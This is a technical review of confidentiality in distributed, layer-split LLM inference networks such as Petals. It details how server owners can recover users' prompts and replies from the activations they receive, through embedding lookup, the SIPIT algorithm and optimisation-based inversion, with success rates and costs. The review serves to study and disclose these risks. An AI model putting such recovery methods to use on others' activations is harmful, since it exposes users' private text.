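SwarmLLM joins its public swarm on first use. Its developers say that the program encrypts all traffic between machines, that the client converts tokens into vectors itself so the first server never receives raw tokens, and that servers in the middle of the chain never receive the output as text. Even if these claims are accurate, they offer little confidentiality. The embedding table is public, so the first server can use it to look up the tokens from the vectors it receives. The last server computes the output before encrypting it for the user, so that server's owner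 can read the reply.

An optional mode addresses these two weaknesses by keeping the first and last blocks on the user's own machine, which adds about one round trip per token. According to the README, no remote machine then sees the prompt or the reply. Remote machines still receive activations, though, so whether the prompt stays hidden depends on how much those reveal. SwarmLLM's developers also list defences against people who register many machines, including reputation scores and a check for clusters of machines on the same part of the internet. Someone could avoid the check by renting computers from several providers, and a server that computes correctly while copying everything would earn a good reputation. An outside tester confirmed that SwarmLLM can connect two machines behind home routers, but this did not test confidentiality.

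OpenHydra, which names Petals as its inspiration, claims that "No peer sees your full query". If a system splits a model by layers, every server receives an activation for each token of the prompt, so such a claim can hold only if those activations can't be turned back into text. OpenHydra also adds a token economy, so the chance to earn money might influence how servers behave.

### A paid network with deposits

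Payment attracts owners who have no interest in the project and gives them a reason to cut corners. Lin and Zhang propose an "Open Inference Market" in which any owner who passes an admission test can work. The network holds each payment for several days while some jobs are rerun as a check. A worker caught cheating loses all pending payments. These act as a deposit, so a new worker needs hardly any capital.

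They describe BeeNet as an early working example. Its workers run whole models instead of splitting them, but its trust arrangements are relevant here. According to its public pages, BeeNet confirms earnings after seven days, and its operator audits jobs by repeating them. An owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that a 350-watt card producing 100 tokens per second for one user at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce the same amount of text. An honest owner would therefore lose money, and could save electricity by secretly running a smaller model. If the card handles many requests together and reaches 400 tokens per second, the electricity cost falls to $0.019, so an honest owner would earn more than the electricity costs.

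Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests, all of which succeeded. Sixteen of them went to two models with settings that always pick the highest-scoring token, and each model's outputs were identical word for word. This suggests that repeating a job can expose a false result when the hardware and settings are the same. All the requests went to machines labeled as having RTX 4090 cards, so the test can't show how well this works across the mixed hardware of independent owners. They also didn't try to catch a cheating worker.

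Deposits don't protect confidentiality, because audits can't detect copying. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that someone who resells prompts might gain more than their calculation of penalties assumes. In their design, outside workers receive only jobs that the user has explicitly allowed strangers to read. Sensitive jobs stay on machines that the user trusts or that the operator runs, at least until hardware that can keep its owner from reading the data is ready for wider use. Audits also create another copy of the data, because the service has to keep the original prompt until the challenge period ends so that it can repeat the job.

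Deposits would also be harder to enforce in a network that splits models. When one worker runs the whole model, an auditor who finds a wrong answer knows which worker produced it, but in a chain of 22 servers, the auditor has to work out which server's activations were wrong before taking a deposit.

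## What does each participant see during inference?

A server in Petals receives vectors instead of text. How much its owner can learn from them depends mainly on which blocks the server holds. The table lists what reaches each participant and what the standard software keeps, but an owner who changes the software can keep everything that arrives.

| Participant | What arrives | What the software keeps |
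|---|---|---|
| Client | the prompt as text, and every server's output | all the activations it has sent |
| First server | a vector for each token of the prompt, then one for each new token | keys and values for its blocks |
| Middle server | activations from the server before it | keys and values for its blocks |
| Last server | activations from the server before it | keys and values for its blocks |
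| Relay | traffic to and from a server behind a firewall | its open connections |
| Hash-table peer | servers' records and clients' lookups | a share of the records |
| Auditor (only proposed) | answers to its own tests, or a copy of a user's activations | depends on the scheme |

The client needs the plain text, which is harmless if the client runs on the user's own computer. But in Borzunov and colleagues' chat website, the web server acted as the client, and they let other people build applications on it. Someone using such an application might reveal the text to the application's developer and the server's operator before it reached the swarm.

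### The first server: the whole conversation

Because the embedding table is public, the first server's owner can download it and match each of the client's vectors to a token. In the example from Luo and colleagues, the phrase "It is in the spirit" begins with token 1026. If the first vector matches row 1026 of the table, the prompt begins with "It", and the owner can recover the other four words the same way. Some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed vector for each position before the first block. Those vectors are public too, so the owner can subtract them.

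The owner compares a received vector *v* with the table's vector *E*(*t*) for every token *t*, and picks the token with the smallest squared distance ‖*v* − *E*(*t*)‖². Petals compresses activations to 8 bits, so *v* may differ slightly from the correct token's vector, but that vector only has to be closer to *v* than all the others. For example, suppose vectors had just three numbers, with (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) for "cat" and (0.3, −0.4, 0.6) for "dog". A received vector of (0.21, −0.49, 0.90) has a squared distance of 0.0002 from "cat" and 0.106 from "dog", so the token is "cat".

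BLOOM's table has 250,880 rows of 14,336 numbers. Comparing one vector with every row takes about 3.6 billion multiplications, roughly 2% of the number needed to run the model on that token. The owner doesn't have to train anything or guess what the prompt is about. The method works as well on a random password as on an ordinary sentence because it identifies each token separately.

The first server's owner can use the same lookup to read the reply, one token behind the user, because after picking a token, the client sends its vector to that server to begin the next step. In the algorithm that Borzunov and colleagues published in 2023, the client stops as soon as it has picked the last token, so that token stays private unless the user continues the conversation and the client has to send it.

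The first server sometimes receives more text than the user does. Petals supports beam search, a method that develops several candidate replies in parallel and drops the weaker ones. The client sends the new tokens of every candidate, plus a list of numbers that the servers use to match each one to the earlier candidate it continues. The first server's owner can therefore read the discarded drafts and work out when the client dropped them.

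Replacing a failed server exposes the text to another owner. If the first server goes offline near the end of a long reply, its replacement receives all the stored vectors, so two owners will have received almost the entire conversation.

Qu and colleagues avoid this exposure by having the client run the first blocks itself. A Petals client holds no blocks unless its user also runs a server.

### Middle servers and the last server

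A middle server receives activation vectors that each depend on the current token and the ones before it. They no longer match rows of the embedding table, so reverse lookup fails, but other methods often recover the prompt.

The owner of a middle server can also run the activations it receives forwards through the rest of the model and the output layer to predict the next token at every position. The remaining blocks are public, and the server has received activations for every token since the session began. This follows from the design and doesn't require much hardware. The text is already complete, so all of it can go through the model in a single pass, and even with offloading, the owner copies each block's parameters to the GPU only once.

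The last server's owner can skip this step, because the server already computes the final activations. Applying the public output layer to them gives the same scores that the client uses to pick the next token. If the client always picks the highest-scoring token, the owner can read the exact reply. If the client picks randomly according to the scores, the owner gets only probabilities. The owner can usually guess a token with a 90% probability, but the probabilities don't show which of five equally likely words the client picked.

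The prompt also leaks at the last server, though less completely. When the model first processes the prompt, the last server outputs a vector for every position, and the output layer turns each vector into a prediction of the next token. These predictions will often be right for stock phrases and common grammar, but they will be less accurate for names, addresses and account numbers, which are often what the user most wants to hide.

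In the systems that Qu and colleagues describe, the last participant holds the output layer and produces each token, so its owner sees the reply directly. Keeping the output layer on the client, as Petals does, hides only the random part of choosing each token.

### Relays, hash-table peers and auditors

According to Petals' *FAQ*, a server that can't accept incoming connections keeps a long-term connection to another machine in the swarm, which relays requests to it. The relay's owner can't read the activations if the client and the server encrypt their traffic end to end. Otherwise, the owner of a relay in front of the first server could learn as much as that server's owner.

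The machines that store the distributed hash table receive records about servers, but not prompts or activations. In the Petals source code, these records have fields for a server's speed, software version, available adapters, remaining cache space, latency to other servers and whether it uses a relay. The owner can add a public name. A client that looks up which servers hold a model reveals its address and its interest in that model to the machines that answer. An observer who repeatedly checks a server's remaining cache space might be able to tell roughly when it is busy.

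How much an auditor learns depends on the scheme. The spot checks that Borzunov and colleagues proposed in 2023 wouldn't need any user's data, because validators would send servers their own test requests. But running the same input through three separate chains would reveal the full conversation to three server owners, because each chain has its own first server.

Under their 2022 proposal, in which servers publish hashes, an auditor checking a server's answer needs the activations that the server received, and can learn from them whatever the server's owner could. The hashes might also leak the reply. While the model is generating text, the first server's input at each step is the vector of a single token, so with BLOOM there are only 250,880 possible inputs. As the proposal stands, anyone could hash every token's vector in advance and match the published hashes to tokens. Mixing a secret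 random number into each hash would prevent this, as long as only the client, the server and the auditor knew the number.

### What encryption hides, and what it doesn't

Encrypted connections stop outsiders, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, from reading the activations. As in Mesh LLM, though, the servers still have to decrypt them. In Petals (2023), the client compresses activations before sending them, which reduces the amount of data but doesn't hide anything from the receiving server.

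Outsiders can still observe the size and timing of encrypted messages. At 8 bits per number, BLOOM's activations take up about 14 kilobytes per token, so a 500-token prompt produces a first message of about 7 megabytes. Each token of the reply adds another small message, so an observer can estimate the reply's length by counting these messages. Padding the messages to a standard size would hide the exact length of the prompt but require sending more data. To hide the length of the reply, the client would have to keep sending messages after the reply was complete.

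The servers learn these details more precisely:

- **Addresses.** The client opens a connection to every server in the chain. Unless a relay stands between them, each owner learns the client's IP address, which usually reveals the internet provider and approximate location. Servers that the client pings but doesn't choose learn it too.
- **Length.** Every server receives one vector per token, so it can count the tokens of the prompt and the reply even if its owner can't read them. The servers also keep track of how many tokens they have already processed.
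- **Timing.** The servers know when a session starts and ends, and how long the user waits before sending another message.
- **Adapters.** If a client requests a particular adapter, its name may reveal the task. An adapter for summarizing medical notes, for example, would be informative even without the text.

None of this identifies a user with certainty, since several people can share an IP address and one person can use several. But an owner whose server handles many sessions could link those from the same address and infer when someone uses the model and for how long.

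Long pauses can also spread the text to more servers. In one version of the code, Petals by default ends a session after 30 minutes, or after a server has waited 60 seconds for the next input. A user who takes two minutes to write a follow-up question therefore loses the attention caches. The client then has to send the earlier conversation again, and may choose a different chain of servers.

### Attention caches and experts

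A server's attention cache also stores information about the text. In the first block, a token's value depends only on the token itself, and its key depends on the token and, in some models, its position. The server's owner can calculate the first block's keys and values for every token in the vocabulary and compare them with the cache, much as with the embedding table. A leaked first-block cache therefore reveals the prompt. In later blocks, keys and values also depend on the preceding tokens, so recovering the text takes more work.

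The cache gives the server's owner little new information, because the server computed it from activations it had already received. It matters more if other people can get it, for instance by renting the same GPU afterwards or reading a file to which the server has moved its memory. According to Petals, a server sets aside half a gigabyte per BLOOM block for caches, enough for four users with texts of the maximum length, so one GPU's memory can hold several people's conversations at once. Deleting caches at the end of each session would protect users from whoever uses the GPU next, but not from an owner who has already copied them.

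Mixture-of-experts models can also leak information through routing. In each block, a small part of the network called a router chooses which experts process each token. If a system puts a block's experts on different machines and sends each token only to the chosen ones, the traffic shows which experts the router picked, even when the connections are encrypted. If one server holds the entire block, the server's owner learns nothing from the router's choices that the activations don't already contain.

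If a block has 128 experts and the router picks eight for each token, there are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. This is only an upper limit on how much the choices could reveal, because routers use some combinations much more often than others, the choice depends on context as well as on the token, and several experts may share a machine. But an attacker can combine the choices from many blocks and, since the model is public, run likely prompts through it and compare the resulting choices with the observed traffic. The expert-splitting method in Mesh LLM doesn't create this traffic pattern, because each machine answers requests alone.

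### Training data, trained vectors and labels

Fine-tuning can expose much more text than a chat. A batch of 64 texts of 128 tokens each contains 8,192 tokens, and the first server can identify all of them using the embedding table. Petals clients can divide a batch among several servers, but this helps little if they go through the training data more than once. If a client randomly assigns each text to one of two first servers in each of three passes through the data, each server receives about seven eighths of the texts at least once.

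The trained parameters can also leak. In soft prompt tuning, the client stores the trainable vectors but sends their current version to the first server with every batch. By the end of training, the server's owner has a finished or nearly finished copy and can use it with the public model. If the task also needs a classifier, the classifier stays with the client. In a variant called prefix tuning, each block has its own trainable vectors, and the Petals client packs these together with the activations and sends each server the ones for its blocks.

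In the grey-box setting that Qu and colleagues study, each server likewise holds only its share of an adapter. The adapter is made with LoRA, a popular method that adds small matrices to the model's existing ones. If all the server owners colluded, they could assemble the whole adapter.

Gradients can reveal the labels of the training examples. Suppose a client is training a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative by applying a weight vector for each class, *w*₊ and *w*₋, directly to the model's final activation. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, the gradient that the client sends back to the last server is

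- −*p*(*w*₊ − *w*₋) for a positive review
- *p*(*w*₊ − *w*₋) for a negative review.

The gradients for the two classes point in opposite directions, so the last server's owner can divide a batch into its two classes without knowing either weight vector. Reading a single review would probably show which class is which. The owner can also tell from the length of each gradient how wrong the classifier was about that example. With more classes or a more complicated classifier, the pattern is less clear, but the gradients still depend on the labels.

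### Choosing a position in the chain

A curious owner can choose to host the first blocks instead of waiting for the load-balancing rule to assign them. Petals has an option that keeps a server on a chosen range of blocks, meant for volunteers who notice that the servers for those blocks are unreliable. The FAQ doesn't describe using this option to get the first block, but nothing in the design prevents it. A BLOOM block takes up 3 GB of GPU memory including its caches, and the server needs another 2–3 GB for temporary data, so a gaming card with 8 GB is enough to host one block.

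The client must still choose that server over others with the same block. Owners can also set their server's reported throughput by hand, and someone with many servers could capture a larger share of the traffic. Users can exclude particular servers in the Petals client, but this only works against owners they already suspect, and those owners might return under a new identity.

In the first paper, the Petals developers warned about the first blocks and advised using trusted servers or a private swarm. In one version of the project's README, they warn that servers may be able to recover both inputs and outputs, without limiting this to the first blocks, and ask people not to use the public swarm for sensitive data. This broader warning fits the design better, since the last server's owner can often read the reply. On the project's package page, they give a milder notice that other people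 will help process users' data, and suggest a private swarm if the data is sensitive.

The stricter README adds that the people running a private swarm should be authorized to process the data, as well as trusted. A hospital might trust a neighbouring university's computing staff and still have no right to show them patient records. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues gave the example of several labs or small companies that all have access to the same private dataset and pool their machines to process it. The servers can then reveal the dataset only to organizations that already have it, but each lab's questions about the data would still be visible to the others.

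## Why do activations reveal the exact prompt?

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that designers of split systems often treat the step from text to activations as a privacy boundary. These designers rely on the exact words disappearing before the activations reach a middle server. That expectation seems reasonable, since the vectors the server receives match no row of the embedding table. By then, several blocks have mixed each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, rescaled the results and passed them through functions that can return the same output for different inputs.

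A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so only certain vectors can enter the model. The individual steps can be irreversible in general and still produce a different output for each of these vectors. For example, squaring turns both 2 and −2 into 4, so a number can't always be recovered from its square. But if the only possible inputs are 1, 2 and 3, each has a different square, and the result identifies the input.

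An activation is also large enough to hold the text. Identifying one of BLOOM's 250,880 tokens takes 18 bits, so a 2,000-token prompt fits in 36,000 bits. A single BLOOM activation takes up about 115,000 bits, even after compression. The size of an activation therefore doesn't force the model to discard any of the prompt, though this doesn't prove that the model keeps all of it.

### Testing one token at a time

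Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the activation at position *t* depends only on the first *t* tokens. An attacker who knows the first *t* − 1 tokens can append each token in the vocabulary in turn, run the public blocks on the result, and check which candidate produces the activation that the server received. The matching candidate is the next token in the prompt, and the attacker then repeats the process for position *t* + 1.

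*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a vocabulary of three symbols. The version below uses the words "dogs", "chase" and "cats", and each activation is a made-up pair of numbers. The user's prompt is "dogs chase cats".

| Known so far | Activation received | Try "dogs" | Try "chase" | Try "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
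| nothing | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.4) |
| dogs | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| dogs chase | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.9) |

The word "cats" produces a different activation in each row because the words before it differ, so the attacker has to recover the prompt from left to right.

The attacker needs at most nine tests, although there are 27 possible three-word prompts. The difference grows very quickly with prompt length. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but an attacker who works through one position at a time needs at most about a million tests.

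This works only if the attacker has the model's parameters up to the layer in question and the activations for every position. In a Petals swarm, every server's owner has both. Different candidate tokens must also produce different activations. If two of them produced the same activations at every step, a 50-token prompt would have 2⁵⁰ possible readings, about a million billion.

### A proof that prompts don't collide

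A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models of the usual kind are almost certain to be injective. Write **r**(*s*; *θ*) for the activation at the last token of prompt *s* in a model with parameters *θ*. If the parameters start at random values and the developers train them by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

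*s* ≠ *s*′ implies **r**(*s*; *θ*) ≠ **r**(*s*′; *θ*)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The same holds partway through the model, since the first few blocks are a smaller model of the same kind. The theorem therefore also covers the activations that middle servers receive.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the model's parameters, *θ*, as the variable. Let *h*(*θ*) be the squared distance between the two prompts' activations, so the prompts collide where *h* is zero. The model is built from additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar smooth operations. These are all real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them exactly near any point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so *h* is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper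 has no area.

One set of parameters that gives the two prompts different last activations is enough to show that *h* is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can switch off the blocks, so that the last activation is the last token's vector plus a vector for its position, and choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the token there into the last activation.

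The second step is that the random starting values have no chance of landing exactly on a set without volume, because developers draw them from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Suppose a model had a single parameter *θ*, and its activation was e^*θ* for one prompt and 1 + *θ*² for another. These are equal only at *θ* = 0, and a number drawn from a bell curve is exactly 0 with probability zero. Each pair of prompts has its own set of such values, but there are finitely many pairs, so the combined set still has no volume.

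Training can't push the parameters into a collision either. One step of gradient descent replaces *θ* with *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *L* is the error on the training examples and *η* is the step size. This map is also real-analytic. Except on another set with zero volume, it can stretch and bend parameter space but can't flatten a solid region into a curve. The parameters therefore still follow a continuous distribution after each step, and the argument about the starting values applies again. This holds for any choice and order of training examples.

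### What the theorem doesn't cover

Someone who sets parameters by hand can easily create collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of two tokens with the same embedding vector. If two prompts differ only in which of these tokens they use, they produce identical activations throughout the model. Random starting values and ordinary training have no chance of producing such collisions.

The proof also requires smooth activation functions (the curves that the feed-forward networks apply to individual numbers), which excludes ReLU, an older function with a sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known model families and found that all of them use smooth functions. But several of these families, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, and their routers break the smoothness because a tiny change in the parameters can send a token to a different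 expert and make its activation jump. The proof therefore doesn't cover these models as it stands, though this doesn't mean that collisions occur in them.

The formal model gives each position its own learned vector, as GPT-2 does. Llama and many other newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In such a model, if prompts don't begin with a special start token, a prompt of one token and a prompt that contains that token twice have the same activation at the last token. The attention step mixes identical values, so the result is the same whatever weight each one gets. This exception doesn't protect users of a swarm, because servers can count the tokens.

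Actual training also differs from the idealized version. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, the usual training algorithm, but doesn't cover clipping (cutting off overly large updates) or low-precision arithmetic. Both are common, and whether injectivity still holds with them is an open theoretical question.

The theorem's most important limit for an attacker is that it guarantees only that two activations differ, not by how much. The difference could be far smaller than a computer's rounding error. Only measurements can show how far apart activations are in real models.

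### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, general web text and computer code, and compared the last activations of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first block, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The closest pairs they inspected were almost identical pieces of code, often with a few extra line breaks at the end of one.

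Randomly chosen prompts are a fairly easy test because most have little in common. The researchers therefore took the ten prompts whose activations were closest to others and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this gave more than 34 billion pairs to compare per prompt, or 343 billion in total. Again they found no collisions, either in Gemma or in GPT-2 Small. This test is closer to an attacker's task, which is to tell apart prompts that differ only in their last token.

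A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, calls these results a useful sanity check but not very significant, because a search can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It also reports that thousands of people on X tried to disprove the paper with screenshots of different prompts that got the same answer. Those screenshots don't contradict the theorem, which is about activations, because two different activations can easily lead to the same next token. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this directly by putting 10,000 different passages before "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", yet in Llama-3.1-8B the last activations were at least 0.046 apart after the first block and at least 6.2 apart after the last.

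Rounding activations coarsely enough can cause collisions, where different prompts produce identical activations. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits per value, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The 8-bit compression in Petals is therefore unlikely to cause collisions.

The two papers seem to disagree about longer prompts because they measure separation differently. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between activations in GPT-2 and Gemma grow over the first few tokens and then level off. Von Strauss found that separation shrinks as prompts get longer, using a measure that relates the distance between two activations to the number of positions at which the prompts differ. The plain distance matters more for an attacker who tests one token at a time.

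### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues turned token-by-token matching into an algorithm called SIPIT. It starts with an empty text and, at each position, tries tokens until one produces an activation within a small tolerance of the received activation. It then adds that token and moves to the next position. With *T* tokens in the prompt and |*V*| in the vocabulary, SIPIT needs at most *T* × |*V*| trials. Under the assumptions of the theorem, it recovers the prompt exactly with probability one.

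SIPIT can recover the prompt even if the received activations are slightly inaccurate. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at a given position. SIPIT finds the right token if the error in the received activation is less than Δ/2. For example, if the closest candidates are 0.10 apart and the error is 0.04, the received activation is 0.04 from the right candidate and at least 0.06 from every other. With an error above 0.05, it could be closer to a wrong candidate. The Δ/2 limit covers the worst case, so recovery may also succeed with larger errors. The attacker doesn't know Δ in advance, but can start with a small tolerance and increase it if no token matches.

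Trying tokens in random order would take too long with a large vocabulary, so SIPIT uses a trial vector for the current position to choose which token to test next. It calculates how to change the vector to bring the resulting activation closer to the received one. After each change, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. This method changes only the order of the trials, so the guarantee stays the same.

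The researchers tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, 90 of them ordinary sentences and 10 random sequences. It recovered all of them exactly, in 28 seconds on average on one A100 GPU. Random-order search also recovered all of them but took 3,890 seconds. A method that only searches for an approximate prompt took even longer and recovered none. Słowikowski and Majewski later ran the published code on 100 ten-token prompts of their own and also recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token.

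Larger models took longer. SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without an error on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights compressed to 4 bits. It took 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. On average it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

SIPIT needs the activations at every position. In principle, the last activation alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text from it to future work. Someone who steals only the last activation therefore has a much harder task than a server's owner.

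### Guessing likely words first

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues published a similar attack in *Hidden No More* (2025) at the machine-learning conference ICML a few months earlier. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had described or demonstrated it before. An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes the method in detail. The method assumes an honest-but-curious participant and public model weights, which matches the position of a curious server owner in Petals.

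An attacker who repeats a server's calculation will rarely get exactly the same activation, especially on different hardware. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a GPU doesn't always add in the same order. The attack therefore adds up the absolute differences between the attacker's activation vector and the server's, and accepts a token if the total is below a threshold. If no token passes, it takes the closest. The researchers set a threshold for each layer using 50 sample prompts, and an attacker could do the same in advance.

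The attack uses a language model to predict the next token from the text recovered so far, and tests the most likely tokens first. This reduces the average number of trials per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Decoding a 50-token prompt then typically takes about two minutes instead of many hours.

Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with activations from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. They used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens from web pages collected after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The attack decoded every prompt perfectly at all six tested layers of Gemma and the first four of Llama. It failed on one prompt at Llama's layer 21 and three at layer 26, so an attacker near the end of Llama's 32 layers did almost as well as one at the start.

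The few errors mostly involved line breaks, hyphens or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these cases, the language model ranked a wrong token highly, so the attack tested it before the correct one and accepted it because it was just below the threshold. Searching the whole vocabulary would have avoided this but taken longer.

Guessing likely words first should help less with passwords and account numbers, which are hard to predict. The attack can still find them because it eventually tries every token, but it needs more trials. SIPIT doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't rely on predictable text. On 100-token prompts in GPT-2, it took 107 seconds for random sequences and 146 seconds for text like the model's training data. An attacker could use predictions for ordinary words and switch to SIPIT's method when the predictions fail.

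### What short tests can't show about long prompts

The main tests used prompts of 10 to 100 tokens, much shorter than the whole documents and long conversations people often give language models. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, without an error. They also timed SIPIT on prompts of up to 200 tokens. Thomas and colleagues report almost perfect recovery in a few trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens.

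Long prompts are harder to recover because after one wrong token, every later trial starts from the wrong text, and even the correct token no longer produces the right activation. Small tests can easily miss an error rate that would matter in longer prompts. SIPIT recovered 500 tokens in a row for each of the two 4-bit models, but if each token had a 0.6% chance of going wrong, a result this good would still occur about one time in twenty. At that error rate, SIPIT would recover a 1,000-token prompt perfectly only about once in 400 attempts.

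The experiment by Thomas and colleagues is stronger evidence because it covers up to 50,000 tokens per layer. Even in the worst case, layer 26 of Llama, the attack decoded 99.7% of prompts perfectly. If the error rate per token stayed the same, the attack would recover about 94% of 1,000-token prompts without a mistake.

An attacker can also detect a wrong token, then go back and try another. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments with GPT-2, a correct token reproduced the received activation almost exactly. After a wrong one, the mismatch rose sharply and stayed high, and by the end of the prompt the total mismatch was about ten billion times as large. This jump would be less clear if the attacker's hardware rounds differently from the server's. The attacker also doesn't need the whole prompt, since the first half of a medical letter may be revealing enough.

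Time is a smaller obstacle, because the owner of a server can save the activations and decode them later. At the speeds reported for Llama-3.1-8B, a 1,000-token prompt would take SIPIT about 15 hours and the attack by Thomas and colleagues about 40 minutes. These estimates assume that each token takes as long as in a short prompt, but later tokens take somewhat longer because attention has more text to cover. Larger models would also take longer, since every trial runs through bigger blocks.

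### Should activations count as the user's text?

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue from their results that anyone who stores or transmits them should have the same data-protection duties as someone who handles the text. Bell's *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) similarly describes a stored activation as a functionally lossless record of the input. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating a model's final activations as being as sensitive as the text.

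The argument partly responds to *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority on how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to language models. The authority argued that a model's parameters don't contain personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this concerns parameters and training data, while their own results concern activations and users' prompts. The two positions are therefore compatible. According to *Do LLMs store personal data?*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Hamburg authority also held that the GDPR can apply to the inputs and outputs of a system that uses a language model. That leaves open how to classify the activations in between.

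Others dispute the Hamburg view even for parameters. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* argues that models memorize some of their training data, so the GDPR can continue to apply after training. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model before treating the model as anonymous. If regulators applied the same test to activations, the attacks described here would be strong evidence against treating them as anonymous, at least where the model is public and the recipient has the activations for every position.

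The argument is weaker in other situations. Someone who holds activations from a secret model can't run the blocks to test candidates, and someone who has only the last activation has no efficient way to recover the whole prompt. The GDPR covers only information that relates to an identifiable person. A question about the boiling point of water may not qualify, although the server's owner usually has the user's IP address.

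If activations were treated as text, every server owner in a volunteer swarm's chain would be handling the user's words, including owners who had no intention of decoding them. A user's request to delete a conversation would have to reach every server that had kept its activations, and nobody could check whether the owners had complied.

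## How well do prompt recovery attacks work against split models?

Thomas and colleagues and the developers of SIPIT recovered prompts almost perfectly by testing tokens one at a time on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In these tests, the attacker had the same blocks as the earlier servers. Other researchers have attacked models eight times as large, models that the user has privately adapted, and models whose earlier blocks the attacker can't inspect. Their success rates range from 13% to almost 100%, depending on what the attacker knows and, for some methods, on how many blocks the prompt has passed through.

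An attacker in an open swarm normally has all the model's weights, so the highest recovery figures are the relevant ones for the swarm's users. The lower figures matter more to someone who runs a private adapter or to an organization that splits a model it hasn't published.

### With all the weights

Qu and colleagues considered it too slow to test the whole vocabulary at every position when attacking large models. Their attack instead searches for vectors that could have produced the activations, then turns those vectors into tokens.

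The attacker starts with one random vector for each token of the prompt and runs these vectors through the public blocks. The result won't match the received activations, so the attacker adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this 2,000 times. The difficulty is that the vectors can take values that no token has. In a deep model, many such meaningless inputs produce nearly the right activations, and the search easily ends at one of them. Qu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for straying from real tokens. The attacker minimizes

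‖*F*(*v*) − *A*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ minₜ ‖*vᵢ* − *E*(*t*)‖²

where *A* is the received activations, *F* the blocks before the attacker's server, *vᵢ* the trial vector at position *i*, and *E*(*t*) the embedding of token *t*. The first term shrinks as the trial vectors reproduce the activations, and the second as each vector approaches the nearest real token. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

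In the second stage, the attacker goes through the prompt from left to right. At each position, the candidates are the ten tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the trial vector, plus the ten to which a small language model (Llama-7B) assigns the highest probability given the text recovered so far. The attacker runs each candidate through the blocks and keeps the one whose activation is closest to the received one. For example, if the trial vector is nearest to "boat" but the second-nearest token, "ship", reproduces the activation better, the attacker chooses "ship" over "boat".

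The researchers simulated a chain in which three, four or five participants shared the 80 blocks of Llama-65B equally. The first participant was the client, and one of the others was honest-but-curious. The researchers used 150 prompts from each of three datasets: airline reviews, medical texts and European Court of Human Rights cases. In the main test, the attacker was the last of four participants and had to work back through 60 blocks. Token accuracy on the airline reviews was 88.4%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was similar for two other models of about the same size, at 92.8% for Llama-2-70B and 88.9% for OPT-66B.

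The earlier methods failed for different reasons. The one that reached 22.8% trains a model to write out the prompt, but this model receives the activations only at the start, so its text drifts from the prompt as it gets longer. An older method by Song and Raghunathan gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and adjusts the weights. Qu and colleagues proved that the signal for adjusting them almost vanishes when the vocabulary is large. That method recovered 0.4% of the tokens after only four blocks of Llama-7B and none after eight.

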